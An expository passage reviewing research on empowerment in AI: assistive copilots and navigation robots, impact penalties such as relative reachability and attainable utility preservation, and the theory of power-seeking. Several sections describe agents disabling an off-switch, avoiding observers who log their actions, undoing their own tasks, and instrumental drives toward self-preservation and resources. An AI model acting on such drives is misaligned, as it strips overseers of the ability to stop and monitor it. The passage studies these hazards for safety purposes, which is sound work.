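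A fixed order of priority, as in Asimov's laws, would avoid the need for weights. Salge and Polani objected that almost everything a robot does slightly affects the person's empowerment, so the robot would never get to the other two measures. They also doubted that a strict order was always desirable. Asimov's laws would require a robot to let every robot on Earth be destroyed rather than give one person a scratch. The game companion broke this order by saving itself first, but a player might well accept a minor wound to keep a companion.

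They suggested that measuring human empowerment over a long enough horizon might make the other measures unnecessary. Working robots that respond to people increase what people can do later, so a robot concerned only with human empowerment would have reason to preserve itself and remain responsive. On this view, losing all robots would reduce what people can do far more than a scratch would.

They did not test this conjecture. It would replace the choice of weights with a forecast, which could be wrong. A robot that predicted that people would lose more by stopping it than by letting it run would still have a reason to keep away from the button. That fits Salge and Polani's doubts about kill switches, but it makes a person's ability to stop the robot depend on the robot's predictions.

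### Assistance without guessing the goal

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, came to human empowerment through a practical problem in assistance. An assistant usually tries to infer a person's goal from their actions and then helps them achieve it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment") that this can fail if the person behaves in ways the assistant's model does not expect, or if the true goal is not among those the assistant considers. Polani, still at Hertfordshire, was one of the six authors, and the paper cites both the game companion and the Three Laws proposal.

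Their introductory example is a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that they want door B and opens only B. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D as well would not raise it further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

Du and colleagues were also concerned about autonomy. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry the person past them or move them aside. Either might be right in some circumstances, but the second leaves the person in charge of where to go. They trained the assistant with the reward

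R = R(original) + c · E(human),

where the first term covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

The first test was a grid in which heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know which cell the person was trying to reach. It estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. The researchers compared this with goal inference over 100 trials, counting a trial as a failure after 1,000 steps. The table gives success rates and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

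| Type of assistance | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Faster substitute for empowerment | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

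When the list of goals was short and correct, goal inference always succeeded and took fewer steps, because the assistant did not open up routes the person had no use for. When the list was wrong or long, the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal itself. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so both were stuck. Du and colleagues noted that the assistant would have moved the block if it had switched to empowerment at that point, and they proposed combining the two methods.

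The substitute in the last row made it possible to train an assistant while a person was using it. The program simulates random action sequences and measures the variance of the final states instead of calculating a channel capacity. This is quick, but variance measures how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many a person can choose between. If a person can reach only the positions −10 and 10, the variance is 100 and their empowerment is 1 bit. If they can reach every whole number from −10 to 10, the variance of an even spread is only 36.7, but their empowerment is 4.39 bits. Variance also includes randomness that nobody controls, and the researchers acknowledged that their method assumes the noise is similar everywhere.

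They used this substitute in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could alter the player's commands but could not see the flags. Du and colleagues trained one copilot with the empowerment bonus and one without, and first paired them with deliberately flawed simulated pilots. With a pilot that took a wrong action 30 per cent of the time, the copilot trained with the bonus landed 30.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 8.5 per cent for the other. With a pilot that tended to repeat its previous action, the bonus made almost no difference (37.3 against 38.4 per cent).

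Twenty people then flew 50 episodes with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The researchers varied which copilot came first to offset the effect of practice. On average, the players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without. The copilot had learned to slow and steady the lander, although nobody had programmed it to.

The study gives weaker support to the claim that the method preserves autonomy. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Comments suggested that the copilot made the lander more stable but reduced the player's control over the side thrusters. The measure could not capture this trade-off well because player and copilot steered the same craft,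 and the bonus rewarded states from which the lander could reach many positions, regardless of who was steering.

When the researchers set the weight c too high, the copilot overrode the player and kept the lander hovering. A hovering lander can still reach many places, while a landed one can reach almost none, so the copilot kept the player's options open by preventing the landing. In 2024, Myers and colleagues continued the Berkeley work on assistance without goal inference.

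### Robots among pedestrians

A few months before *AvE*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) applied human empowerment to robot navigation in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taking the measure directly from Salge and Polani. The researchers, from BMW and the University of Amsterdam, wanted a robot that could cross a crowd without disturbing anyone, but found it hard to write a reward for considerate behavior. Their reward gave three quarters of its weight to pedestrians' empowerment and the rest to reaching the goal safely.

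The robot estimated each pedestrian's empowerment with a variational bound, using a map of who was nearby and how they were moving. In simulations with five pedestrians, it took 10.9 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 10.6 for a leading method called SARL. The pedestrians took 9.1 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 around the SARL robot. They also took 9.1 seconds when the robot was invisible to them and had to do all the avoiding, so the empowerment robot apparently did not slow them down. It sometimes waited for people to pass, whereas the SARL robot cut ahead.

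The pedestrians in those tests followed a standard collision-avoidance program. The researchers also asked 30 people to steer one pedestrian in a simulator and rate the robot's social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment robot received the highest scores. *AvE* claims to be the first work, to its authors' knowledge, to successfully use empowerment to assist real users. These ratings complicate that claim, although sharing a space with a robot is not quite the same as being assisted by one.

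*In Search of a Lost Metric* (Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues, 2025) used human empowerment to evaluate robots rather than to train them. The researchers, from Virginia Tech and the Honda Research Institute, argued that the usual measures, such as personal distance and how natural a robot's movements look, do not capture how the robot affects people's freedom to move. In simulations, human empowerment differed significantly between navigation policies, in ways the researchers found consistent with intuitive social behaviour. They proposed using it alongside existing measures.

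This kind of evaluation works for any robot, however its designers trained it. The result shows that the measure can distinguish between policies, but not that people prefer the policies with higher scores. Showing that would require ratings from people who had met the robots. Baddam and colleagues define human empowerment as a maximum over a person's possible policies, but they train the network that represents the person to reproduce observed actions. Their estimate may therefore be closer to the influence pedestrians actually exert than to the most they could exert. It also covers only one time step ahead, so it can detect a robot that blocks someone's next step more easily than one that closes off a route further on.

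Salge and Polani considered one person at a time, as did Du and colleagues, but a robot in a crowd affects several people at once. Later papers, including *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), have proposed broader objectives. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows the risk of considering only one person. In its simulations, an assistant that helped its user could reduce a bystander's empowerment, because actions that would otherwise have taken the bystander to different future states all led to the same one.

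## When did safety researchers begin to treat empowerment as a hazard?

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley considered making a machine keep its own empowerment low, while Guckelsberger and colleagues were programming a game companion to protect the player's empowerment. The idea takes up only a few paragraphs of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems about accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend. Other researchers later built penalties for agents that affect the world too much, but the best-known ones measure something other than empowerment.

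### The vase and the bucket

Suppose a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer could penalize breaking the vase, but would then need more penalties for damaging the walls, shorting out a socket and everything else that might go wrong. Amodei and colleagues called this the problem of negative side effects. They expected side effects to be bad on average, since people may already have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. They also hoped for a general solution, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

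One approach on their list was to penalise change. Penalising any difference from the starting state would make the robot resist changes made by people or by nature, so they suggested comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stayed passive. "Passive" has to be defined carefully, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive in any useful sense.

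Amodei and colleagues also wanted to keep robots out of positions where they could easily cause damage. Their example is a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics. Even if the robot never intends to use the water there, Amodei and colleagues would prefer it to leave the bucket outside.

Empowerment seemed to suit this case because it depends on what an agent could do. Earlier research had rewarded agents for empowerment, and the proposal was to reverse the sign. In symbols, the agent would maximise

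R − λE,

where R is the reward for the task, E is the agent's empowerment, and λ sets how much the agent loses for each bit. Amodei and colleagues called this approach "Penalize Influence" and then gave three reasons why it would not work as it stood.

### A button, a notebook and a broken vase

If an agent can press or not press a button that cuts the power to a million houses, the button counts for only one bit. This follows from the definition. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about the actions, so with two actions

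I(A; S) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Over n steps, the limit rises to n bits, but the extra bits would reflect when the agent pressed the button, not how many homes lost power. If the agent had a separate switch for every house and could set them all at once, its empowerment would be a million bits, although the worst it could do would be the same. Amodei and colleagues concluded that empowerment measures the precision of an agent's control more than its total impact. Klyubin and colleagues had valued empowerment's neutrality about consequences, but that neutrality is a defect in a safety penalty.

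It even weakens the bucket example. The robot can also pour the water out in the corridor, and a puddle there is as distinct an outcome as a ruined computer. Taking the bucket into the electronics room does not raise the robot's empowerment unless the room gives it more outcomes to choose between. The penalty would discourage the robot from picking up the bucket, but not specifically from carrying it somewhere dangerous.

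The objection about an onlooker is, conversely, that an agent has the maximum possible empowerment if someone writes down everything it does, even if its actions have no other effect. Over a horizon of ten presses, the agent with the two lamp buttons gets only 1 bit from the lamp alone, because only the last press determines the lamp's final state. If the notebook records every press, each of the 1,024 sequences leads to a different state of the world, which gives 10 bits.

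This calculation uses the state of the world as the channel's output, as Amodei and colleagues did. Under the 2005 definition, the output is the agent's own sensor reading, so the notebook counts only if the agent can later read it. Neither version makes a good penalty. The first would give an agent a reason to avoid anyone who logs its actions, even though people need to monitor it. The second would let the agent reduce its penalty by covering its camera, without giving up any influence.

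Finally, an agent might break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. While the vase is intact, the agent can break it or leave it alone, and this choice gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Once the vase is broken, both actions lead to the same result, so the agent loses that bit. If the penalty applies at every step, leaving the vase intact for 100 steps adds 100λ in penalties, so the agent does better to break it at once.

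One could try to repair this by penalising only empowerment above the level the agent would have had by doing nothing. Breaking the vase on its own would then bring no reward. But the agent could still take a key and break a vase to offset the gain, because its total empowerment would stay the same.

All three objections therefore hold for the version of empowerment that Amodei and colleagues used. They still found the example encouraging because it showed that a simple measure could capture a very general notion of influence. They left it to later researchers to find a variant that tracked harmful influence more closely.

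### Relative reachability

The methods that followed mostly compared the world with what it would have been without the agent's actions. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind divided the penalty for side effects into a baseline, which is the state used for comparison, and a deviation measure, which is the rule for how much a difference from that state counts. They tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures.

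A baseline should separate the agent's effects from what would happen anyway. In one example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person is about to eat a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent that has to keep the starting state reachable would take the sushi away. They instead used an inaction baseline, the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere.

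For the deviation measure, they compared how easily the agent could reach every possible state:

d(S; S′) = Σₓ max(C(S′; x) − C(S; x), 0).

S is the current state, S′ is the baseline, and C(S; x) is the coverage of state x, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how easily the agent can get from S to x. In the simplest version, without randomness, coverage is 1 if the agent can reach x at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the number of states the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can.

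A room with two vases, each either intact or broken, has four possible states if we ignore the agent's position. The agent can reach all four while both vases are intact. Breaking one vase makes two states unreachable, and breaking the other makes a third unreachable, so the penalty rises from 2 to 3. If the penalty depended only on whether the agent could restore the starting state, it would be the same for one broken vase as for two, and the agent would have no reason to spare the second.

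Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in a small gridworld where a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every move. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, from which the agent cannot retrieve it, and a path two moves longer pushes the box to the side. The researchers also kept a safety score, hidden from the agent, which subtracted 10 more points if the box ended up in the corner. The safe path had a safety score of 43, and the unsafe one had 35.

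The agent with the relative reachability penalty took the safe path for penalty weights from 0.05 to 2. Two simpler penalties failed at every weight. One was based on the distance from the baseline, and the other on whether the agent could restore the starting state. Once the agent has moved the box in any direction, it can no longer return both the box and itself to where they started, so the second penalty penalizes all the paths equally. The program computed the penalties with full knowledge of the environment, so the result shows what a correctly calculated penalty would do, but it is little evidence of whether an agent could learn to calculate one.

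Relative reachability penalizes an agent for losing options but not for gaining them, so a robot could carry the bucket into the electronics room without a penalty as long as it could carry the bucket out again.

### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, wanted to penalise gains as well. In the blog post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner started from the idea that an event is bad for us if it reduces our ability to achieve our goals. Turner then dropped the value judgement and defined impact as any change in the ability to achieve goals. This definition covers both an agent that uses up resources and can no longer do other things and one that acquires resources and can do almost anything. Turner hoped that penalising such changes would weaken an agent's incentives to improve itself, protect itself and gather resources.

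Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, turned the idea into a method that they could test on learning agents. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of goal i after action a in state s, which means how well the agent could do at that goal if it pursued it from then on. The penalty compares each action with ∅, the action of doing nothing:

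Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent then divides this penalty by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), its total attainable utility if it does nothing, and maximises its task reward minus λ times the scaled penalty. Because of the division, the designer's choice of units for the auxiliary rewards doesn't affect the result.

For example, suppose an agent that does nothing could get 6 points on one auxiliary goal, which needs a key, and 4 on another, which needs a vase. Taking the key and breaking the vase would change these to 9 and 1. The total is still 10, so a penalty on the net change would be zero. The absolute changes add up to 6, or 0.6 after scaling.

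The table compares the three penalties in simple cases, assuming that relative reachability ignores travel time and that some auxiliary goals involve the key or the vase.

| What the agent does | Penalty on empowerment | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up a key it can put back | Goes up | None | Applies |
| Breaks a vase | Goes down | Applies | Applies |
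| Takes the key and breaks the vase | May stay the same | Applies to the loss | Applies to both changes |

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary reward functions at random, 30 by default, instead of trying to choose meaningful ones. They expected an action that ruined the unknown correct goal to usually change the attainable utility of many random goals too. In a box-pushing world similar to the DeepMind one, five random goals were enough.

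Their most interesting test for the history of empowerment involved an off-switch. Unless the agent disabled the switch within two steps, the episode ended before it could reach its goal. The best outcome was for the agent to leave the switch alone and be shut down without the reward. An ordinary learning agent disabled the switch. So did an agent with the relative reachability penalty, because staying switched on does not put any state out of reach. The agent with the full version of attainable utility preservation left the switch alone. Avoiding shutdown would have greatly increased its ability to achieve nearly every auxiliary goal, and the penalty counted those increases. When the researchers changed the penalty to count only decreases, the agent disabled the switch.

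The successful agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world. A simpler version, which had no model and compared only the next step, failed. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns one point per step. Under the researchers' discount, which gives later points less weight, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, so it is only 1 instead of 250.

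### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Relative reachability requires computing how easily the agent can get from every state to every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of states. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley made a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of game levels based on John Conway's *Game of Life*, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. They wrote that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

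*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) addressed that challenge with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, although it was not designed to relate to the task or to safety. The researchers then trained the agent to make grey patterns in marked areas and measured how much it disturbed existing green patterns, which did not affect its task reward.

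On the task with the most random activity, the agent earned 111 per cent of a standard agent's reward and caused 39 per cent of its side effects. This was an advance on earlier work in gridworlds with a few dozen states, since SafeLife levels have billions. Results on the other tasks were weaker. On one, the penalty removed only a quarter of the side effects, and a simple penalty for changing any cell did much better. On another, the agent caused 63 per cent of the standard agent's side effects, but it was also somewhat less successful at the task. The researchers tested the agents on the levels used in training, although in a separate experiment with a new level in every episode, the agent still caused fewer side effects than the standard agent.

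The researchers could not explain why one auxiliary goal worked so well, or why four or eight worked worse, even though more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The SafeLife agents also used the one-step comparison, which had failed the off-switch test. The 2020 results are therefore good evidence that the method can protect fragile patterns in a complicated world, but they don't show that it stops an agent from resisting shutdown at that scale.

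### Were these successors to the empowerment penalty?

Krakovna and colleagues took the problem of side effects from Amodei and colleagues, but built their measure in response to research on reversible exploration and a 2017 proposal for "low impact" AI by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. Although they cite Klyubin and colleagues and describe empowerment as related, they discuss the effects of maximising it, not of minimising it. They expected an empowerment-maximising agent to avoid accidents such as breaking a vase, which reduce what it can reach, but also to take sushi away from a diner.

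They could not see how to build a satisfactory penalty from empowerment. If an agent destroyed the sushi and put a vase on the belt in its place, its empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the damage. They still drew on empowerment research, suggesting that an agent could estimate reachability by learning a set of policies for reaching different states, as Gregor and colleagues had done to approximate empowerment. They also thanked Shakir Mohamed, who had brought empowerment into deep learning, for conversations about the work.

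Turner and colleagues mentioned the 2016 penalty but dismissed it in a sentence as "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding" (the way a designer describes the agent's choices). This criticism is partly true. If the designer treats every pair of steps on the open grid as a single action, one-step empowerment rises from 2.32 to 3.70 bits, even though the agent's abilities have not changed. But listing the same action twice makes no difference, because channel capacity counts only distinguishable results.

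They described their method as unifying earlier ideas about side effects, low impact and reachability, with relative reachability as a special case. Turner had also written in an earlier post that impact "isn't quite about information-theoretic empowerment". In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Turner agreed with the host, Daniel Filan, that the paper belonged roughly to the research programme on minimising side effects.

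The connection thus consists of shared problems and citations. But attainable utility preservation is closer in substance to the 2016 proposal than relative reachability is, because it also penalises an agent for becoming more capable of affecting the world. Turner later reprinted the paper in a doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). By then, Turner and others had developed POWER, a separate measure of an agent's ability to achieve many goals.

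### What doing nothing means

Much of the later criticism concerned the baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) pointed out that doing nothing is often dangerous. If an agent is driving a car on a motorway, inaction probably leads to a crash. An agent penalized for every difference from that outcome would be penalized for keeping the car on the road. A penalty that counts only losses avoids this problem, but it lets the agent do any harm that the crash would have done anyway. The 2018 paper had already acknowledged this weakness, with the example of an agent that spills coffee in the car.

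Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, arguing that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, and that a bad default is not a side effect of the agent's actions. This is a reasonable account of responsibility for a robot that happens to be near an accident, but it fits a driver badly, because preventing the crash is the driver's job.

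Researchers also disagreed about when to start the comparison. Suppose an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that world, so the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to match the baseline. Lindner and colleagues call this kind of undoing "offsetting". Turner and colleagues had restarted the comparison at every step to prevent it.

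But some offsetting is useful. In an example from the 2020 DeepMind paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent when it opens the door. After that, the default of doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Attainable utility preservation would even penalize the agent slightly for closing it, since saving the vase is a change from that default.

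Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to comparing the agent's situation with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start. They replaced the penalty with a reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks, counting only those the agent could also have carried out after doing nothing. In worlds without randomness, this reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability. They also tried estimating the reward with a neural network. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, calculating the reward exactly took more memory than was available, but agents using the network caused about one side effect per game, compared with three for ordinary agents.

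One proposal for stopping an agent from undoing its own task was for the designer to keep rewarding it for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues objected that this would give the agent a new reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded that nobody had found a baseline that allowed useful offsetting and prevented harmful offsetting.

### How much, and what kind of, impact

A penalty also needs the right weight, λ. In the off-switch experiments and the related gridworlds, the episode ended when the agent reached the goal, and the agent could then achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1, which made the agent's net reward for finishing 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. Agents in SafeLife also stopped moving when the weight was too high.

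Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high penalty weight, λ, and lowering it until the agent did something useful. Lindner and colleagues replied that the range of good weights may be very narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps could skip over it and go from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe. This is more likely in chaotic environments, where even a small movement eventually changes many details. Better prediction would make the problem worse, because the agent would foresee more of those changes and be penalized for them.

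They also doubted that anyone could measure harm without saying what is valuable. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste. It may choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases more oxygen. Changing λ does not help, because the penalty treats both as waste. The designer could choose auxiliary goals that distinguish poison from oxygen, but would then be back to specifying what matters, which a general penalty was supposed to make easier.

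### Impact penalties in 2026

Recent work on AI agents cites these methods more often than it uses them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning researchers have studied penalties for making states unreachable, while researchers working on agents built on language models have mostly looked for harmful effects when evaluating a finished system, for example by letting it use simulated tools. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies AI agents' actions by whether anyone can reverse them, lists relative reachability among its references.

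*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) reuses the formula for attainable utility preservation more directly. It keeps the sum of absolute differences from a cautious action, but replaces attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts the weight, λ, as failures occur. Overman and Bayati made these changes because the original method requires the designer to compute the best possible result for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose λ, and does not guarantee a limit on how often failures occur.

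*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises a different objection, that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options instead of those of the people it affects. In 2018, Turner had deliberately used what the agent could achieve as a stand-in for what people could achieve, because the latter was much harder to calculate. The substitution works when both need the same things, such as an undamaged factory. It fails when an action takes away something a person needs but the agent has no use for, such as a door key, because the agent's abilities stay the same.

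## Did the theory of power-seeking grow out of empowerment?

By the time Turner began to measure attainable utility, some AI safety researchers had been arguing for a decade that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power. Their argument came from economics and philosophy. Turner and others then formalized part of it as a theorem, using a measure called POWER that resembles empowerment in simple cases.

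### Drives and instrumental goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference presentation, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to break into other machines and copy itself.

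Omohundro's argument starts from a theorem in economics that an agent must behave as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove such flaws and state their goals clearly. They would then protect those goals, because a future version with different goals would work against the present ones. They would also protect themselves and gather space, time, matter and energy, which help with almost any goal.

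In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used the term instrumental convergence for a broader version of this idea, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. The means he listed were self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking its count, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it valued.

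Bostrom also gave exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence, and one without easy access to technology may find that more resources aren't worth the effort of getting them. Competition with equally powerful agents also complicates the argument.

The founders of empowerment had recommended seeking control when an agent has no better guide. Omohundro and Bostrom reached a similar conclusion by arguing that almost any goal would lead an agent to seek control. Neither Omohundro's abstract nor the talk mentions empowerment. Bostrom credits Omohundro's "two pioneering papers" and cites no work on empowerment.

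### From ability to POWER

Some AI researchers replied that fears of power-seeking machines project human instincts onto software. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle part of that dispute mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A later version appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Such a process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. A reward function represents a goal, here by assigning a number to each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values later rewards. When γ is near 1, the agent values them almost as much as immediate ones.

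Turner and colleagues followed a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a single goal R, the optimal value V*(s, γ) measures how well an agent in state s could do. POWER averages this over many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front turns the total reward over all future steps into a weighted average per step, so the result stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

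Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1). A state that leads to one permanent end state therefore has a POWER of 0.5, while a state from which the agent can choose among four has a POWER of 0.8. The table compares POWER with empowerment, which is log₂ n for a choice among n end states.

| End states the agent can choose between | Empowerment | POWER |
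|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 0.999 |

Both measures rank these states in the same order, but the steps differ in size. Doubling the number of end states always adds 1 bit of empowerment. Going from one end state to two adds 0.167 to POWER, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only 0.0005, because the best of 1,000 random rewards is already close to the maximum.

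Unreliable actions also affect empowerment and POWER differently. Suppose each of two actions leads to its own end state nine times in ten and to the other action's end state one time in ten. Empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53, as it did for the lamp buttons. An agent with a goal aims for the better end state and reaches it nine times in ten, so its POWER is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or 0.633. The noise removes nearly half of the empowerment, but only a fifth of the POWER the agent gains from having a choice.

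### The horizon objection

Now put two forced moves before the choice among four end states, like a corridor with no side doors. Two-step empowerment at the entrance is zero, because the agent is sure to be at the end of the corridor after two steps whatever it does. Three-step empowerment is 2 bits. At the same entrance,

POWER = 0.5 + 0.3γ²,

which is 0.794 when γ is 0.99 and 0.743 when γ is 0.9. The forced moves lower POWER slightly because the agent cannot choose the rewards it collects on the way.

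This explains an objection in Turner's thesis. When Turner first published attainable utility preservation, the objection was that empowerment depended on how a designer described the actions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the thesis that reprints that work, instead calls empowerment "discontinuously sensitive to the arbitrary choice of horizon". Extending the horizon by one step can raise empowerment from zero to its maximum.

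Turner and colleagues also pointed out that empowerment need not converge as the horizon grows. For example, an agent might start in a hall, move into one of two side rooms, and have to return to the hall on its next step. After any odd number of steps it can be in either room, so its empowerment in the hall is 1 bit. After any even number it is always back in the hall, so its empowerment is zero. POWER does not have this problem. It changes smoothly with γ, and in this example it approaches 0.583 as γ approaches 1.

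Two environments can also have the same empowerment at every horizon but different POWER. Suppose an agent walks through one of two rooms to one of two exits, where it then stays. In the first building, each room leads to its own exit, and in the second, both rooms lead to both exits. Empowerment at the entrance is 1 bit at every horizon in both buildings. With γ = 0.5, however, POWER is 0.617 in the first and 0.667 in the second, because only in the second can the agent always combine the better room with the better exit.

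Defenders of empowerment can fairly reply to these examples that POWER also needs a setting for how far ahead to look, the discount rate γ. If the corridor has 100 forced moves, POWER at the entrance is 0.61 with γ = 0.99 but almost exactly 0.5 with γ = 0.9. POWER changes gradually with γ, but the designer still has to choose a value. Turner and colleagues can answer that a reinforcement learning agent already has a discount rate, whereas a horizon is an extra choice. That answer helps less with an agent that has no task, which was the original subject of empowerment research.

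Empowerment can also change gradually, as it does with the weighted sum over horizons that Schneider and colleagues later used. If one extends the sum to all horizons and rescales the weights to add up to one, empowerment at the entrance to the short corridor is 2λ² bits, where λ sets how quickly the weights fall. This has the same form as the formula for POWER. If the channel's output is the agent's whole path instead of its final state, the two buildings get 1 bit and 2 bits. Turner and colleagues suggested a change of this kind, but they preferred POWER because it uses optimal value, which suits decision processes with rewards.

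POWER has its own limitation when the agent barely discounts the future. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can reliably step from either of two states to the other, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the middle and the corner of the walled three-by-three room, which are two steps apart, can differ by no more than 0.02, although two-step empowerment is clearly higher in the middle. POWER then mainly reflects choices that the agent cannot quickly undo.

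### The symmetry argument

POWER describes what an agent could achieve, but the theory also needs to show that agents would choose to gain POWER. Turner and colleagues showed this by rearranging rewards. Suppose an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward stands at a junction. Going left leads to end state A, and going right leads to a choice between end states B and C.

1. Take any reward function that makes going left strictly better. A must have a higher reward than both B and C.
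2. Swap the rewards of A and B and leave the rest alone. B now has the highest reward, so going right is strictly better.
3. Swapping them again restores the original rewards, so every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Left can never have a majority.
4. C has no counterpart on the left. Reward functions that favour C therefore give right an additional advantage.

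With three different rewards, there are six ways to assign them to A, B and C. Going left is best in two and going right in four. Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit, and compare the count to a vote. "Most" means that an option is better under at least as many rearrangements as it is worse. This holds within each orbit separately, so the argument doesn't depend on the uniform random rewards in the earlier examples.

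Their main theorem extends this from end states to long-run patterns of behaviour, such as moving around a loop. It applies under these conditions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited time. Rewards along the way make no difference.
- The larger set of patterns contains a copy of the smaller one. Swapping states in pairs has to turn every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger set.
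- Neither set shares any states with the other patterns the agent might have reason to choose. Otherwise the swap could also change the value of those alternatives.

Under these conditions, optimal agents tend to end up in the larger set. If that set also contains a useful pattern outside the copy, like C in the example, the tendency toward the smaller set cannot be equally strong.

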